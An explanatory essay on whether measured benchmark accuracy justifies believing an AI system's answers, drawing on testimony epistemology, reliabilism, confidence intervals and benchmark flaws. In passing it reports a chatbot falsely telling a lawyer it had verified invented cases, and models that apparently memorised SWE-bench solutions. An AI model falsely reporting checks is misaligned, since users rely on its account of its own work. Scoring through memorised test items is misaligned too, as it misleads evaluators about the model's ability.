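# Does Measured Reliability Justify Believing What an AI System Says?

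## What it means to take an AI system's word

People now ask AI systems many questions whose answers they cannot check. Whether a system's test results justify believing those answers is a question partly for statistics and partly for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Suppose a medical chatbot has answered 950 of 1,000 medical test questions correctly. The chatbot is built on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. A user who takes one medicine and has just bought another asks whether it is safe to take both, and the chatbot says yes. The user has no medical training and knows nothing about the chatbot's record beyond this test result.

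The 1,000 questions are a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed marking method that developers and outside testers use to compare systems. Many medical benchmarks use multiple-choice questions like those in licensing examinations, which are marked by comparing the chosen letter with an answer key. When the answers are free text, a person or another model has to compare each one with a reference answer, which takes judgement. The usual summary figure is accuracy, the share of all questions that the system answers correctly, with unanswered questions counted as failures. Here it is 950/1,000, or 95%. But accuracy describes those 1,000 questions, and the user asked a different one. The user needs to know the assistant's reliability, which is the probability that a source is right over a stated range of questions and conditions. A benchmark score is one estimate of that probability.

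### Testimony and the right to believe it

The assistant seems to offer what philosophers call testimony, a spoken or written statement that a source presents as true and that a hearer may believe because the source made it. As Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, nobody has the time or the means to master every subject, so everyone depends on what scientists, journalists and other people tell them. Philosophers generally agree that testimony can give knowledge. According to Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, they mostly argue over how and when it does so.

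One answer goes back to David Hume, who wrote in "Of Miracles" (1748) that our confidence in witnesses comes only from "our observation of the veracity of human testimony" and of how facts usually match reports. The modern version of this position is called reductionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines it as the view that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, and that the hearer must have no outstanding reason to think the claim false.

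Reductionists disagree about what the reasons have to show. Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable, a view that C.A.J. Coady, one of its main critics, attributes to Hume. (*Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony* (O'Brien 2020) notes that the sharp opposition between Hume and his contemporary Thomas Reid is partly the work of modern writers.) Elizabeth Fricker, a prominent defender of the demand for evidence, objects that testimony is too mixed for that, since people tend to be very reliable about their own taste in music and much less reliable about politics. Local reductionists therefore ask for reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. In the medical case, the user would reason that the assistant said the two medicines are safe together, that it is usually right about such things, and that the medicines are therefore safe together.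 The score of 950 is supposed to support the second premise. But the user probably read the score on the developer's website, which is more testimony, so a strict reductionist would also ask for the user's reasons to believe the website.

Reid took the opposite view in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764), holding that people have an inborn principle of credulity, "a disposition to confide in the veracity of others". Reid argued that if people learned to trust from experience, their trust should grow with it, yet children are the most trusting of all. Some modern philosophers, including Coady, whose 1992 book did much to revive the subject, agree that a hearer may believe by default unless there is reason for doubt. For example, a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel knows next to nothing about the stranger but still seems justified in believing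 the directions. Critics reply that this default licenses gullibility, because it would equally justify believing an anonymous blogger if the reader knew nothing bad about them.

Neither position lets the user believe the assistant on its word alone. Reid's default rests on a natural human tendency to tell the truth, which matches the tendency to believe. Developers may train a language model to produce mostly true output, but no fact about human nature settles whether they have succeeded, so this has to be found out. Even someone who extends the default to software must give it up when there is good reason for doubt. Many users have heard that language models hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible false statements and present them as fact. The mere possibility of error is not enough to cancel the default, or nobody could believe a human speaker either. Having no idea how often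 errors occur is more serious, and a test score is supposed to provide that information.

### Reliable processes

Reductionists and their opponents both start from the reasons a hearer has or lacks. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, looked instead at where a belief comes from. Perception, memory and good reasoning justify the beliefs they produce, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation do not. Goldman's explanation was that the processes that justify beliefs generally lead to truth and the others often lead to error. This is process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. Justification then comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards is better justified in believing it was one than someone who glimpses it far off. Goldman named no minimum success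 rate but said it was less than perfect, so a justified belief can be false. The believer also does not need to know that the process is reliable.

If that is right, the user's belief about the medicines might be justified even if the user had never heard of the 950 correct answers, as long as believing this assistant usually leads to true beliefs. The score would be evidence of the reliability that justifies the belief. Juan Durán builds on this idea in his theory of computational reliabilism, which uses outward signs of an algorithm's reliability to justify believing its outputs.

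Goldman's own paper complicates this application. Goldman counted only processes inside the believer's nervous system, which excludes the workings of the assistant. The relevant process could instead be the user's habit of believing whatever the assistant reports, but Goldman discussed a similar habit, inferring a claim whenever the Pope asserts it. Goldman thought we would not regard the resulting beliefs as justified even if the Pope were infallible, and tentatively proposed counting only processes that work on any content. A user could also reason from the assistant's score. Reasoning is an acceptable process, but on Goldman's account it yields justified conclusions only when the beliefs it starts from are justified. So the user needs good grounds for every premise used to get from "950 out of 1,000" to "these two medicines are safe together".

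### Instrument or informant

It also matters what kind of source the assistant is. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses a distinction that the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker make between a mere source of information and an informant. People read a thermometer, a mere source, without arguing with it or wondering whether it is sincere, but they challenge an informant's claims, accept retractions and grow impatient at evasion. Blame differs too. In a summary of Billy Wheeler's work on whether robots can testify, *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) observes that we do not strictly blame an instrument for getting things wrong.

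A chatbot fits neither description well. Users can question its answers and get revised ones, as they could with an informant. But most accounts of testimony require that the speaker intend to communicate something. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that current systems have no such intentions, but grants that some philosophers disagree. Elizabeth Fricker (2023), in *Real and Fake Testimony*, calls their output fake testimony because it mimics an intentional act of communication without being one. Others add that a speaker must be able to answer for a claim, and Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines cannot. Bell would keep the concept of testimony unchanged and reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier wherever the two are alike in the ways that matter.

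For test scores, the most important difference between an AI system and a measuring instrument is how far results extend to untested cases. A technician can compare a thermometer with a standard at a few temperatures and trust it in between, because one simple mechanism produces every reading and the readings differ only in degree. Questions about the dose of one drug and the interaction of two others are not connected in this way, so accuracy on one does not establish accuracy on the other. With a human adviser, people fill this gap with what they know about human beings, for example that a pharmacist has been trained and could lose a licence. They have no comparable experience with language models.

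### Why the usual ways of judging a source work badly

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), P.D. Magnus describes five methods people use to decide whether to believe something they read online, and argues that chatbots frustrate all of them.

One reason readers accept a claim is that it comes from a source with an established reputation. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority, because a language model represents the ways people talk and has no separate access to the things they talk about, so it generates text without regard to whether it is true. In 2023 a court fined two lawyers who had cited judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it had replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access.

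This is the most contestable part of the paper. Magnus concedes that a model trained only on records of the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board, but replies that a general chatbot learns from so much other text that this text can overwhelm any such representation. How often that happens has to be measured. The examples are also old, since Magnus's own trials used ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023 and today's systems can browse the web and use outside tools. OpenAI stated in August 2025 that GPT-5 was significantly less likely to hallucinate than its earlier models, though *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the *Misinformation Review*, adds that performance remains uneven across tasks and contexts.

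The other arguments depend less on what happens inside the model. A person's style is a fair guide to what they know, because someone who has learned to talk like a physicist has usually learned some physics too. A language model picks up the style from expert writing and can use it whether or not a given answer is right, so its style is not a reliable guide. Bailey (2025) warns in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility* that many readers still rely on it.

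Checking whether an answer is plausible can still expose a bad one. Magnus once asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, and it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C.I. Lewis. A reader can see that two of those names are wrong without knowing the thesis. Checking plausibility is much less useful for confirming a good answer, because the chatbot gives no dependable sign of when it is guessing. The user with the two medicines, for example, would find "safe" and "not safe" equally plausible.

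Another method is spot-checking, which means asking the source about something one already knows. This works with a human expert because it would be a strange coincidence if the expert's knowledge ran out exactly where one's own does. Magnus found that it can mislead with a chatbot. ChatGPT was often good on inductive risk, a much-discussed topic, but often terrible on the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a closely related topic that appears in only a handful of papers. When asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, it replied that it had no information, but after some discussion of inductive risk it produced several paragraphs. A reader who had checked its answers on inductive risk and then trusted its account of the thesis would have been misled. Magnus's remaining method is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots adds little, and a reader who also consults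 traditional sources hardly needs the chatbot.

A benchmark is an attractive substitute for all this because it is spot-checking on a large scale, done by people who have the answers, and it covers a whole subject instead of only the part that one user knows. Magnus also doubts that a single percentage of true outputs makes sense for chatbots, because one chatbot's rate is no evidence of another's, developers alter their systems between conversations, and answers vary with the topic and wording of the question. These are good objections to a figure reported without saying what it covers, but they don't undermine the narrower claim that one version of the assistant, given these 1,000 questions in this form, got 950 right. They do show why that result may not apply to the user's question, which may be put to a different version, concern a different topic or be worded differently.

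### Four steps from the score to the claim

Spelled out, the inference from the assistant's score to a belief about the two medicines has four steps:

1. The score is sound. The 950 correct answers reflect how well the assistant handles questions of the kind in the test.
2. The score carries over to use. The assistant does about as well on the questions that users really ask, in the way they ask them.
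3. The score applies to this claim. The answer about these two medicines is about as likely to be right as the assistant's answers are on average.
4. The resulting probability is high enough to believe the claim, or to act on it.

Each step can fail while the others hold. If some test questions and their answers appeared in the training text, the assistant may have answered them from memory, in which case 95% overstates its ability even on examination questions. An accurate score may still not carry over to real use, because an examination question clearly states all the relevant facts about the patient, while a real user may misspell a drug's name or forget to mention a kidney complaint.

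The average can also be right for users' questions as a whole and wrong for the one at hand. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 questions were about taking medicines together and that the assistant got 28 of those right. Its accuracy on them was 70%, but nobody could tell this from the total of 950, which includes the other 960 questions. Even if 95% is exactly the right probability for this answer, the user might still be wise to ring a pharmacist before taking the second medicine, since one in twenty such answers is wrong and a wrong one could mean a night in hospital.

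## The argument that measured accuracy is enough

A pharmacist may not be able to explain exactly why two medicines are safe together either. Pharmacists often go by records of what happened to patients who took both, and their advice is none the worse for it. Some philosophers and computer scientists think AI systems deserve the same treatment, so that people may believe a system that has proved accurate enough without knowing how it reaches its answers. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

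1. Someone who asks a question wants a true answer. An explanation helps them decide whether to believe the answer only if it is evidence that the answer is true.
2. Where nobody understands the underlying causes well, checking a method's results gives better evidence than explaining why the method ought to work.
3. People are justified in believing doctors and other experts who get good results, even when the experts cannot fully explain them. A source with an equally good record deserves equal belief, whatever happens inside it.
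4. This AI system has an equally good record, or a better one, on questions like the one at hand.
5. So people are justified in believing its answer, even though nobody can explain how it reached it.

The philosopher Alex John London defends the second premise with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, an operation that removes far more than the tumour, because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early because more of them were developing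 cancer and dying than in the control group. London adds that doctors routinely adjust treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses, using associations that they often could not state. A general preference for systems that people can understand over more accurate ones would therefore lead to some patients' deaths.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, made the same point in 2020 by imagining a cancer patient who must choose between an AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked whether anyone would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. Most people would presumably choose it. But this is a choice about what to do rather than what to believe. If the cure rates were 20% and 10%, the AI surgeon would still be the better choice, even though the patient should expect the operation to fail. Hinton's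 case shows that people who must use one of two sources should use the more accurate one, but not that they should believe all its answers.

London also limits the argument in ways that its users sometimes forget. Structural engineers understand the forces on a bridge well, so their explanations are good evidence that it will stand. In medicine, London would allow an AI system only for the specific tasks on which tests have confirmed its accuracy, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. As London reads the case, the prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who used it to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered asthmatic patients by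 keeping them out.

### Microsoft's diagnostic study

Evidence for the fourth premise has become much stronger since London and Hinton made their arguments. In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study that compared generalist physicians with MAI-DxO, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the orchestrator simulates a panel of medical experts working on a case together. It selects questions for the patient and tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as the results come in.

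The study used a benchmark that Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*. Each case begins with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. Whoever is working on the case then asks questions and orders tests, and a language model called the gatekeeper replies from the full case record. If the record lacks a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result, because a missing result could hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the true one on a five-point scale, on which 4 or 5 counts as correct. This is much closer to a doctor's work than choosing from five listed answers, because nobody supplies the relevant facts or the possible diagnoses in advance.

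Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was 83% accurate on a set of more than 300 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes unusually difficult ones. Physicians who could consult reference materials scored 36%. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO also chose tests with a lower estimated cost.

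The comparison is fairer than Microsoft's earlier one. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate, but those physicians had to work without colleagues, books or AI tools. In the 2026 study, the AI's rate was a little over twice the physicians'. Access to reference materials probably explains part of the change, but a large gap remained.

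That gap is good evidence that an AI system can be a better source than a qualified human, even if its reasoning is harder to follow. Still, MAI-DxO got about one in six of the difficult cases wrong, so a doctor would have good reason to prefer its diagnosis to a generalist's but not to treat it as settled. The physicians were also generalists, whereas a patient with a baffling illness would normally see specialists. The test was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish what would happen to real patients and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. London asked for evidence of that kind, from a trial that compares the system with standard care and measures how patients fare.

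### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán's computational reliabilism is a general theory of when people may believe an algorithm. Durán and Nico Formanek introduced it in 2018 for computer simulations, and Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends it to machine learning. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it produces true outputs most of the time. Like the process reliabilism it grew out of, the theory sets no exact rate. Durán understands reliability as a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up yet, so other evidence can add to or outweigh the assistant's 950 correct answers.

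Durán's main opponents think that justification requires transparency, so people must be able to see how the algorithm arrived at its output. One tool built for this purpose, LIME, imitates a complex algorithm with a simpler model that people can read. If the algorithm predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted in favour of the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that a doctor who uses such a tool still needs a reason to believe that it describes the algorithm correctly. Someone could test this by changing the symptoms and seeing whether the prediction changes as the tool suggests. But then the doctor would believe the tool because of its test results, which is how computational reliabilists propose to treat the algorithm itself.

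Durán proposes three types of reliability indicator for judging an algorithm without looking inside it. One type, *technical performance*, covers how well people have built, tested and maintained the algorithm. It includes benchmarking and validation. An example of validation is comparing a program's forecast of how a disease will progress with the records of earlier patients. These indicators can also count against a system. The makers of Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, tested its software so poorly that they missed bugs that later led to radiation overdoses.

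*Computer-based scientific practice* concerns how well an algorithm incorporates the concepts, theories and expertise of its field. For example, a program that sorts people into healthy and unhealthy needs a defensible definition of health, which programmers cannot settle alone. Expertise may also apply only locally. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, which had been successful in the United States, only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors.

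Durán uses *social construction of reliability* to describe how scientists and the public scrutinise an algorithm and accept or reject it, through debates, clinical trials and attempts to repeat results. The term does not mean that agreement makes an algorithm reliable. Microsoft's study has some support of this kind, since it passed peer review, and outside researchers can download the benchmark's code and apply for access to the cases.

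A benchmark score is thus one indicator among several, and Durán thinks it can mislead badly on its own. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a common measure of classification, which gives the chance that the network would rate a randomly chosen photo from the criminal group as more likely to show a criminal than one from the other group. Durán loosely takes the score to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán still calls it unreliable, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had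 no information about either.

This verdict fits badly with Durán's own definition. If the network could pick out criminals in any new set of photos, its outputs would be true most of the time, so it would be reliable even without a theory of crime. The example is more convincing as a point about evidence. Nothing else known about crime suggests that faces reveal it. The network had therefore probably picked up an incidental difference between the two collections, although Wu and Zhang tried to rule out lighting, camera angle and clothing. It might well fail on photos from elsewhere. What people already know about a subject should affect how much weight they give to a score. The example also depends on knowing that the network used only facial features, which is a fact about how it works, so some transparency is useful even on Durán's approach.

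For the medical assistant, better support would include an independent team repeating the test with new questions, pharmacists checking its advice on combinations of medicines, and a trial with ordinary users. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes another indicator, complementarity, which usually means that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. But Durán admits that he has not worked out how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict, so two people could agree on every fact about the assistant and still disagree about whether it is reliable enough to believe. Durán and Jongsma also argue that even when a result is reliable, a doctor has to consider whether acting on it is desirable.

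### Rare but serious errors

In a 2020 talk, the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that reliabilists pay too much attention to how often an algorithm is right. An algorithm may make an error that is too rare to change its success rate noticeably but so serious that people should stop considering the algorithm reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its navigation software had worked on the earlier Ariane 4 and in testing, but on Ariane 5's faster trajectory it tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format too small to hold the number. One failure after so many successes barely changes the software's success rate, yet no engineer would still call it reliable.

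People judge human advisers similarly. If a pharmacist with a long record of good advice told a customer that a notoriously deadly combination was harmless, the customer would be right to go elsewhere. The pharmacist's success rate would hardly have changed, but the mistake would show that the pharmacist lacked knowledge every pharmacist should have. Humphreys says that serious errors can "undermine the belief that the agent truly knows what they are talking about". The assistant's accuracy would be 95% whether its 50 wrong answers were all harmless slips or included some that recommended deadly combinations.

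Durán accepts that this is a real problem, and first separates random errors from systematic ones. A random error might come from a one-off fault in a calculation. To tell which kind an error is, someone should run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error comes back, it is almost certainly systematic. If it doesn't, it may have been random, and people can still regard the algorithm as reliable.

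What to do about a systematic error depends, for Durán, on what was wrong with the evidence of reliability:

- The evidence may have been good only under certain conditions. A face-recognition program that works on uncovered faces may fail when people wear surgical masks. People should then suspend their belief in its reliability until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program.
- The evidence may have been of the wrong kind, as with Wu and Zhang's reliance on predictive accuracy. When a better indicator becomes available, people must adopt it and give up beliefs that it undermines.
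- An indicator may have been missing altogether. NarxCare, a program that US doctors use to estimate the risk that a patient will misuse drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because it had counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. Nobody had considered that possibility. Durán's remedy is to give more weight to outside scrutiny, for instance by having doctors check a patient's history before they act on such a warning.

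Durán does not expect these rules to cover every case. He concedes that some runs cannot be repeated, as the Ariane launch shows, and that checking every output would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. He also describes relying on outside scrutiny as a partial return to human judgement.

Durán is right that one serious error should not always be enough to make us stop believing an algorithm. Human experts make serious errors too, and people could hardly believe anyone if one were always enough. Humphreys also gives no rule for telling which errors are serious enough. But Durán's rules are more useful to someone who maintains or evaluates an algorithm than to someone who has to decide whether to believe it. Most of them apply only after somebody has noticed an error, and the user with two medicines has no way of noticing one.

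Repeating a run is also a poor test for language models, which can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the assistant wrongly calls a deadly combination safe one time in 50. A single repeat would give the correct answer 49 times out of 50, so an evaluator following Durán's rule would usually attribute the error to chance. But one in 50 people who asked would receive the deadly advice. Whether an error is random matters to the programmer who has to find its cause, but the person who receives it needs to know how often it happens and how much harm it can do.

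Humphreys's conclusion is too sweeping, because a serious error does not cancel an algorithm's successes on unrelated questions. But such an error does give people reason to doubt the algorithm's answers to similar questions, perhaps much more than the error's small effect on average accuracy would suggest. Evaluators should therefore report serious errors separately. A user who knew that none of the assistant's 50 errors could have hurt anyone would be in a much better position than one who knew only that it had scored 95%.

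### Whether users can judge reliability for themselves

Someone has to do this checking, and most users cannot. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, think that computational reliabilists have paid too little attention to the people who use algorithms. They point out that a computer's output leads to a belief only when someone reads and interprets it, and people do this differently. Their main example is a rescue robot that helps police explore dangerous places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. If the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may be certain there is a door ahead, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also maps radiation, but only from solid objects, so an officer who does not know this could think a contaminated laboratory is safe. The same output can therefore lead to reliable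 beliefs in one person and unreliable beliefs in another.

The medical assistant has the same problem. It might correctly say that the two medicines are safe together for people with healthy kidneys, and a user with kidney disease might remember only the word "safe". An evaluator would mark the answer correct even though the user now believes something false and dangerous. The percentage of beliefs formed by using the assistant that are true may therefore be lower than 95%. It may also be higher, if users catch some of the assistant's mistakes.

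Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the success rate needed for a reliable process rises with the moral stakes. They draw on a well-known thought experiment about a driver who remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays and plans to deposit a cheque then. The driver seems to know the bank will be open if a delay would cost only a small fine, but seems not to know this without checking the opening hours if a delay would be disastrous. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes affect knowledge or only what it is sensible to do. Either way, a success rate high enough for a quiz question may be too low for a question about medicines.

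Schmidt and Blatt's most important objection concerns responsibility. Two users might read the same confident answer and the same praise on a developer's website, although only one of them has a reliable assistant. Reliabilists can say that only that user is justified, but this does not help either user decide what to believe. Schmidt and Blatt therefore hold that a responsible user also needs reasons to think the system is reliable. Durán and Formanek ask for such reasons too, but ordinary users mostly cannot access the sources they recommend, which include technical validation and expert knowledge.

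Schmidt and Blatt's solution is certification by independent bodies, which would test systems against recognised standards under constant scrutiny from other experts. Users could then rely on the certifiers' word. Certifiers would need to know the system's main components, its important design choices and the problems its developers expect, so certification again requires some transparency. It also makes users depend on further testimony, which would trouble a strict reductionist. But people already depend on regulators this way whenever they take a prescribed medicine, and public scrutiny gives them some reason to do so.

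A rescue robot is easier to certify than a general chatbot. Police forces can train the officers who operate the robot, and certifiers can check that training along with the machine. Anyone can use a chatbot without training, for almost any question. To help the person with the two medicines, a certificate would have to cover people with no medical knowledge who ask about combinations of medicines in their own words, and the assistant's test included no such people.

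## What a benchmark score shows and how to read it

Even a test that matched real use perfectly would not measure the assistant's accuracy exactly. The test may by chance include more questions that the assistant answers correctly, the answer key may contain mistakes, or the questions may have appeared in the assistant's training text. The percentage correct also does not show what the assistant does when it doesn't have the answer.

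### Sampling error

The 1,000 questions are a sample of the medical questions the test's writers could have asked. Another 1,000 of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different score, perhaps 943 or 956. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, which for 950 out of 1,000 runs from about 93.5% to 96.2% at the 95% level. If many testers each drew a fresh set of questions and calculated an interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the assistant's true accuracy on questions of this kind.

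The interval extends roughly two standard errors each side of the score. The standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true accuracy, is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The figures above come from Wilson's method, which works better for scores near 0% or 100%. Because the number of questions is under the square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions, and small groups of questions have wide intervals. The assistant got 28 of the 40 questions about taking medicines together right, which gives an interval from about 55% to 82%. That is a very imprecise measure of its accuracy on the questions most like the user's.

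The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Medical tests often break this assumption by asking several questions about one patient. If the 1,000 questions came as 200 cases with five questions each, misreading one case could spoil five answers. In the extreme, the assistant would get either all five right or all five wrong in every case. The test would then amount to 200 independent results, and the interval would widen to between 91.0% and 97.3%. Most tests fall between this extreme and full independence. To estimate the equivalent number of independent questions, statisticians divide the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. With five questions per case and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 questions are equivalent to about 333 independent ones, and the interval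 runs from 92.1% to 96.9%.

Repeating the same questions helps in a more limited way, by averaging out the variation in a model's answers to each one. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares companies that run the same AI models for customers. Some of these companies sacrifice accuracy for speed or lower cost. The index's testers now ask a model each question about long documents 25 times instead of 10. After this change and some corrections to the marking, the average 95% interval on those questions shrank from ±4.7 points to ±2.6. The narrower intervals make it easier to tell which companies run a model badly, but repeating questions can't show how the model would do on different ones.

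### When a test finds no errors

Suppose that none of the assistant's 1,000 answers recommended a deadly combination. That does not show that it never would.

If the assistant makes such an error with probability p on each question, and the questions are independent, the chance of n answers without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large, so many clean answers would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

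(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

After 1,000 answers without an error, the error rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If a million people asked such questions, 3,000 of them could get deadly advice. The 40 questions about combinations are more relevant, but there are so few that the error rate could be as high as about 7% even if the system made no errors on them.

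To support a claim of at most one error in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without an error. A single error raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the tester would then need about 47,000 trials in total with no second error. To have a good chance of passing, the system must be much more reliable than the claim requires. A system with a true error rate of exactly one in 10,000 would complete 30,000 trials without an error only 5% of the time, while one with a rate of one in 100,000 would do so about 74% of the time. A benchmark with a few thousand questions cannot support such a claim, even with a perfect score, and rewording the same questions to get more trials would not make those trials independent.

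### Faulty answer keys and leaked questions

Adding questions reduces sampling error but doesn't correct mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 20 of the key's 1,000 answers are wrong. If the assistant answered all 20 of those questions correctly, the marker counted them as errors, and the assistant's real accuracy is 97%. If it made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, perhaps because both relied on an outdated textbook, its real accuracy is 93%. So a key that is 98% correct can add more uncertainty than the choice of questions did.

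In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answer keys and unclear questions in 15 popular benchmarks, using random samples of the larger ones. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model answered differently from the key. They then corrected the wrong keys and removed questions with no clear answer. One arithmetic problem mentioned 14 bags of cookies and then asked how many bags there were, but the answer key listed 2. Another problem referred to ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end.

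Researchers removed 26 of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and corrected one. This cut the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the errors had come from faults in the benchmark. Some developers had stopped reporting GSM8K results because leading models scored about 95% and people assumed that the remaining errors were mostly such faults. Cleaning SVAMP, another arithmetic set, cut the average from 18.8 to 4.3. But on a set of high-school mathematics questions, only 5% of the models' errors came from faults in the benchmark.

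Some of the genuine errors were basic. One question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked how many buses a school trip needed, correctly divided 4,422 pupils by 6 seats to get 737, then rounded up to 738 on the grounds that nobody can hire a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their error counts are well out of date. Still, the results show that a developer who blames the last 5% of errors on the answer key can miss a systematic fault in the model. Vendrow and colleagues probably also missed some bad questions, because their method cannot catch a bad question if every model's answer matches the key.

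OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of programming ability, because its questions had leaked and some of its problems were flawed. The benchmark has 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models could not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working code because it lacked details that the description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name.

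That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, that even a very good programmer would find extremely difficult or impossible to pass. The best score at the time was 80.9%, close to the 84% that remains without those problems. A model that had memorized the original solutions could score higher, and OpenAI found signs of this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled when the software's developers had introduced a setting that the hidden tests required. OpenAI also had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem description. In one case, Gemini needed only the problem's reference number.

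OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken too. Some have tests so incomplete that a partial fix passes. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, although only about 70% were sound, so at least a tenth of the benchmark must have been broken tasks that the model passed. Faulty marking can evidently raise a score as well as lower it, and the score alone does not show which has happened.

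Medical tests are also at risk, because many exam questions and their answers are online. One remedy is to keep questions private. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reports that 60% of its Intelligence Index, a combined measure of general ability, now comes from tests with private questions or answers.

### Accuracy and accuracy when answering

Accuracy counts an unanswered question as a failure. The user with the two medicines already has an answer, so a more useful figure is accuracy when answering, the share of attempted questions the system gets right. The assistant attempted all 1,000 questions, so both figures are 95%. A more cautious assistant with the same knowledge might say "I don't know" to 90 of the hardest questions, get 900 right, and get 10 wrong. Its accuracy would be only 90%, but its accuracy when answering would be 98.9%.

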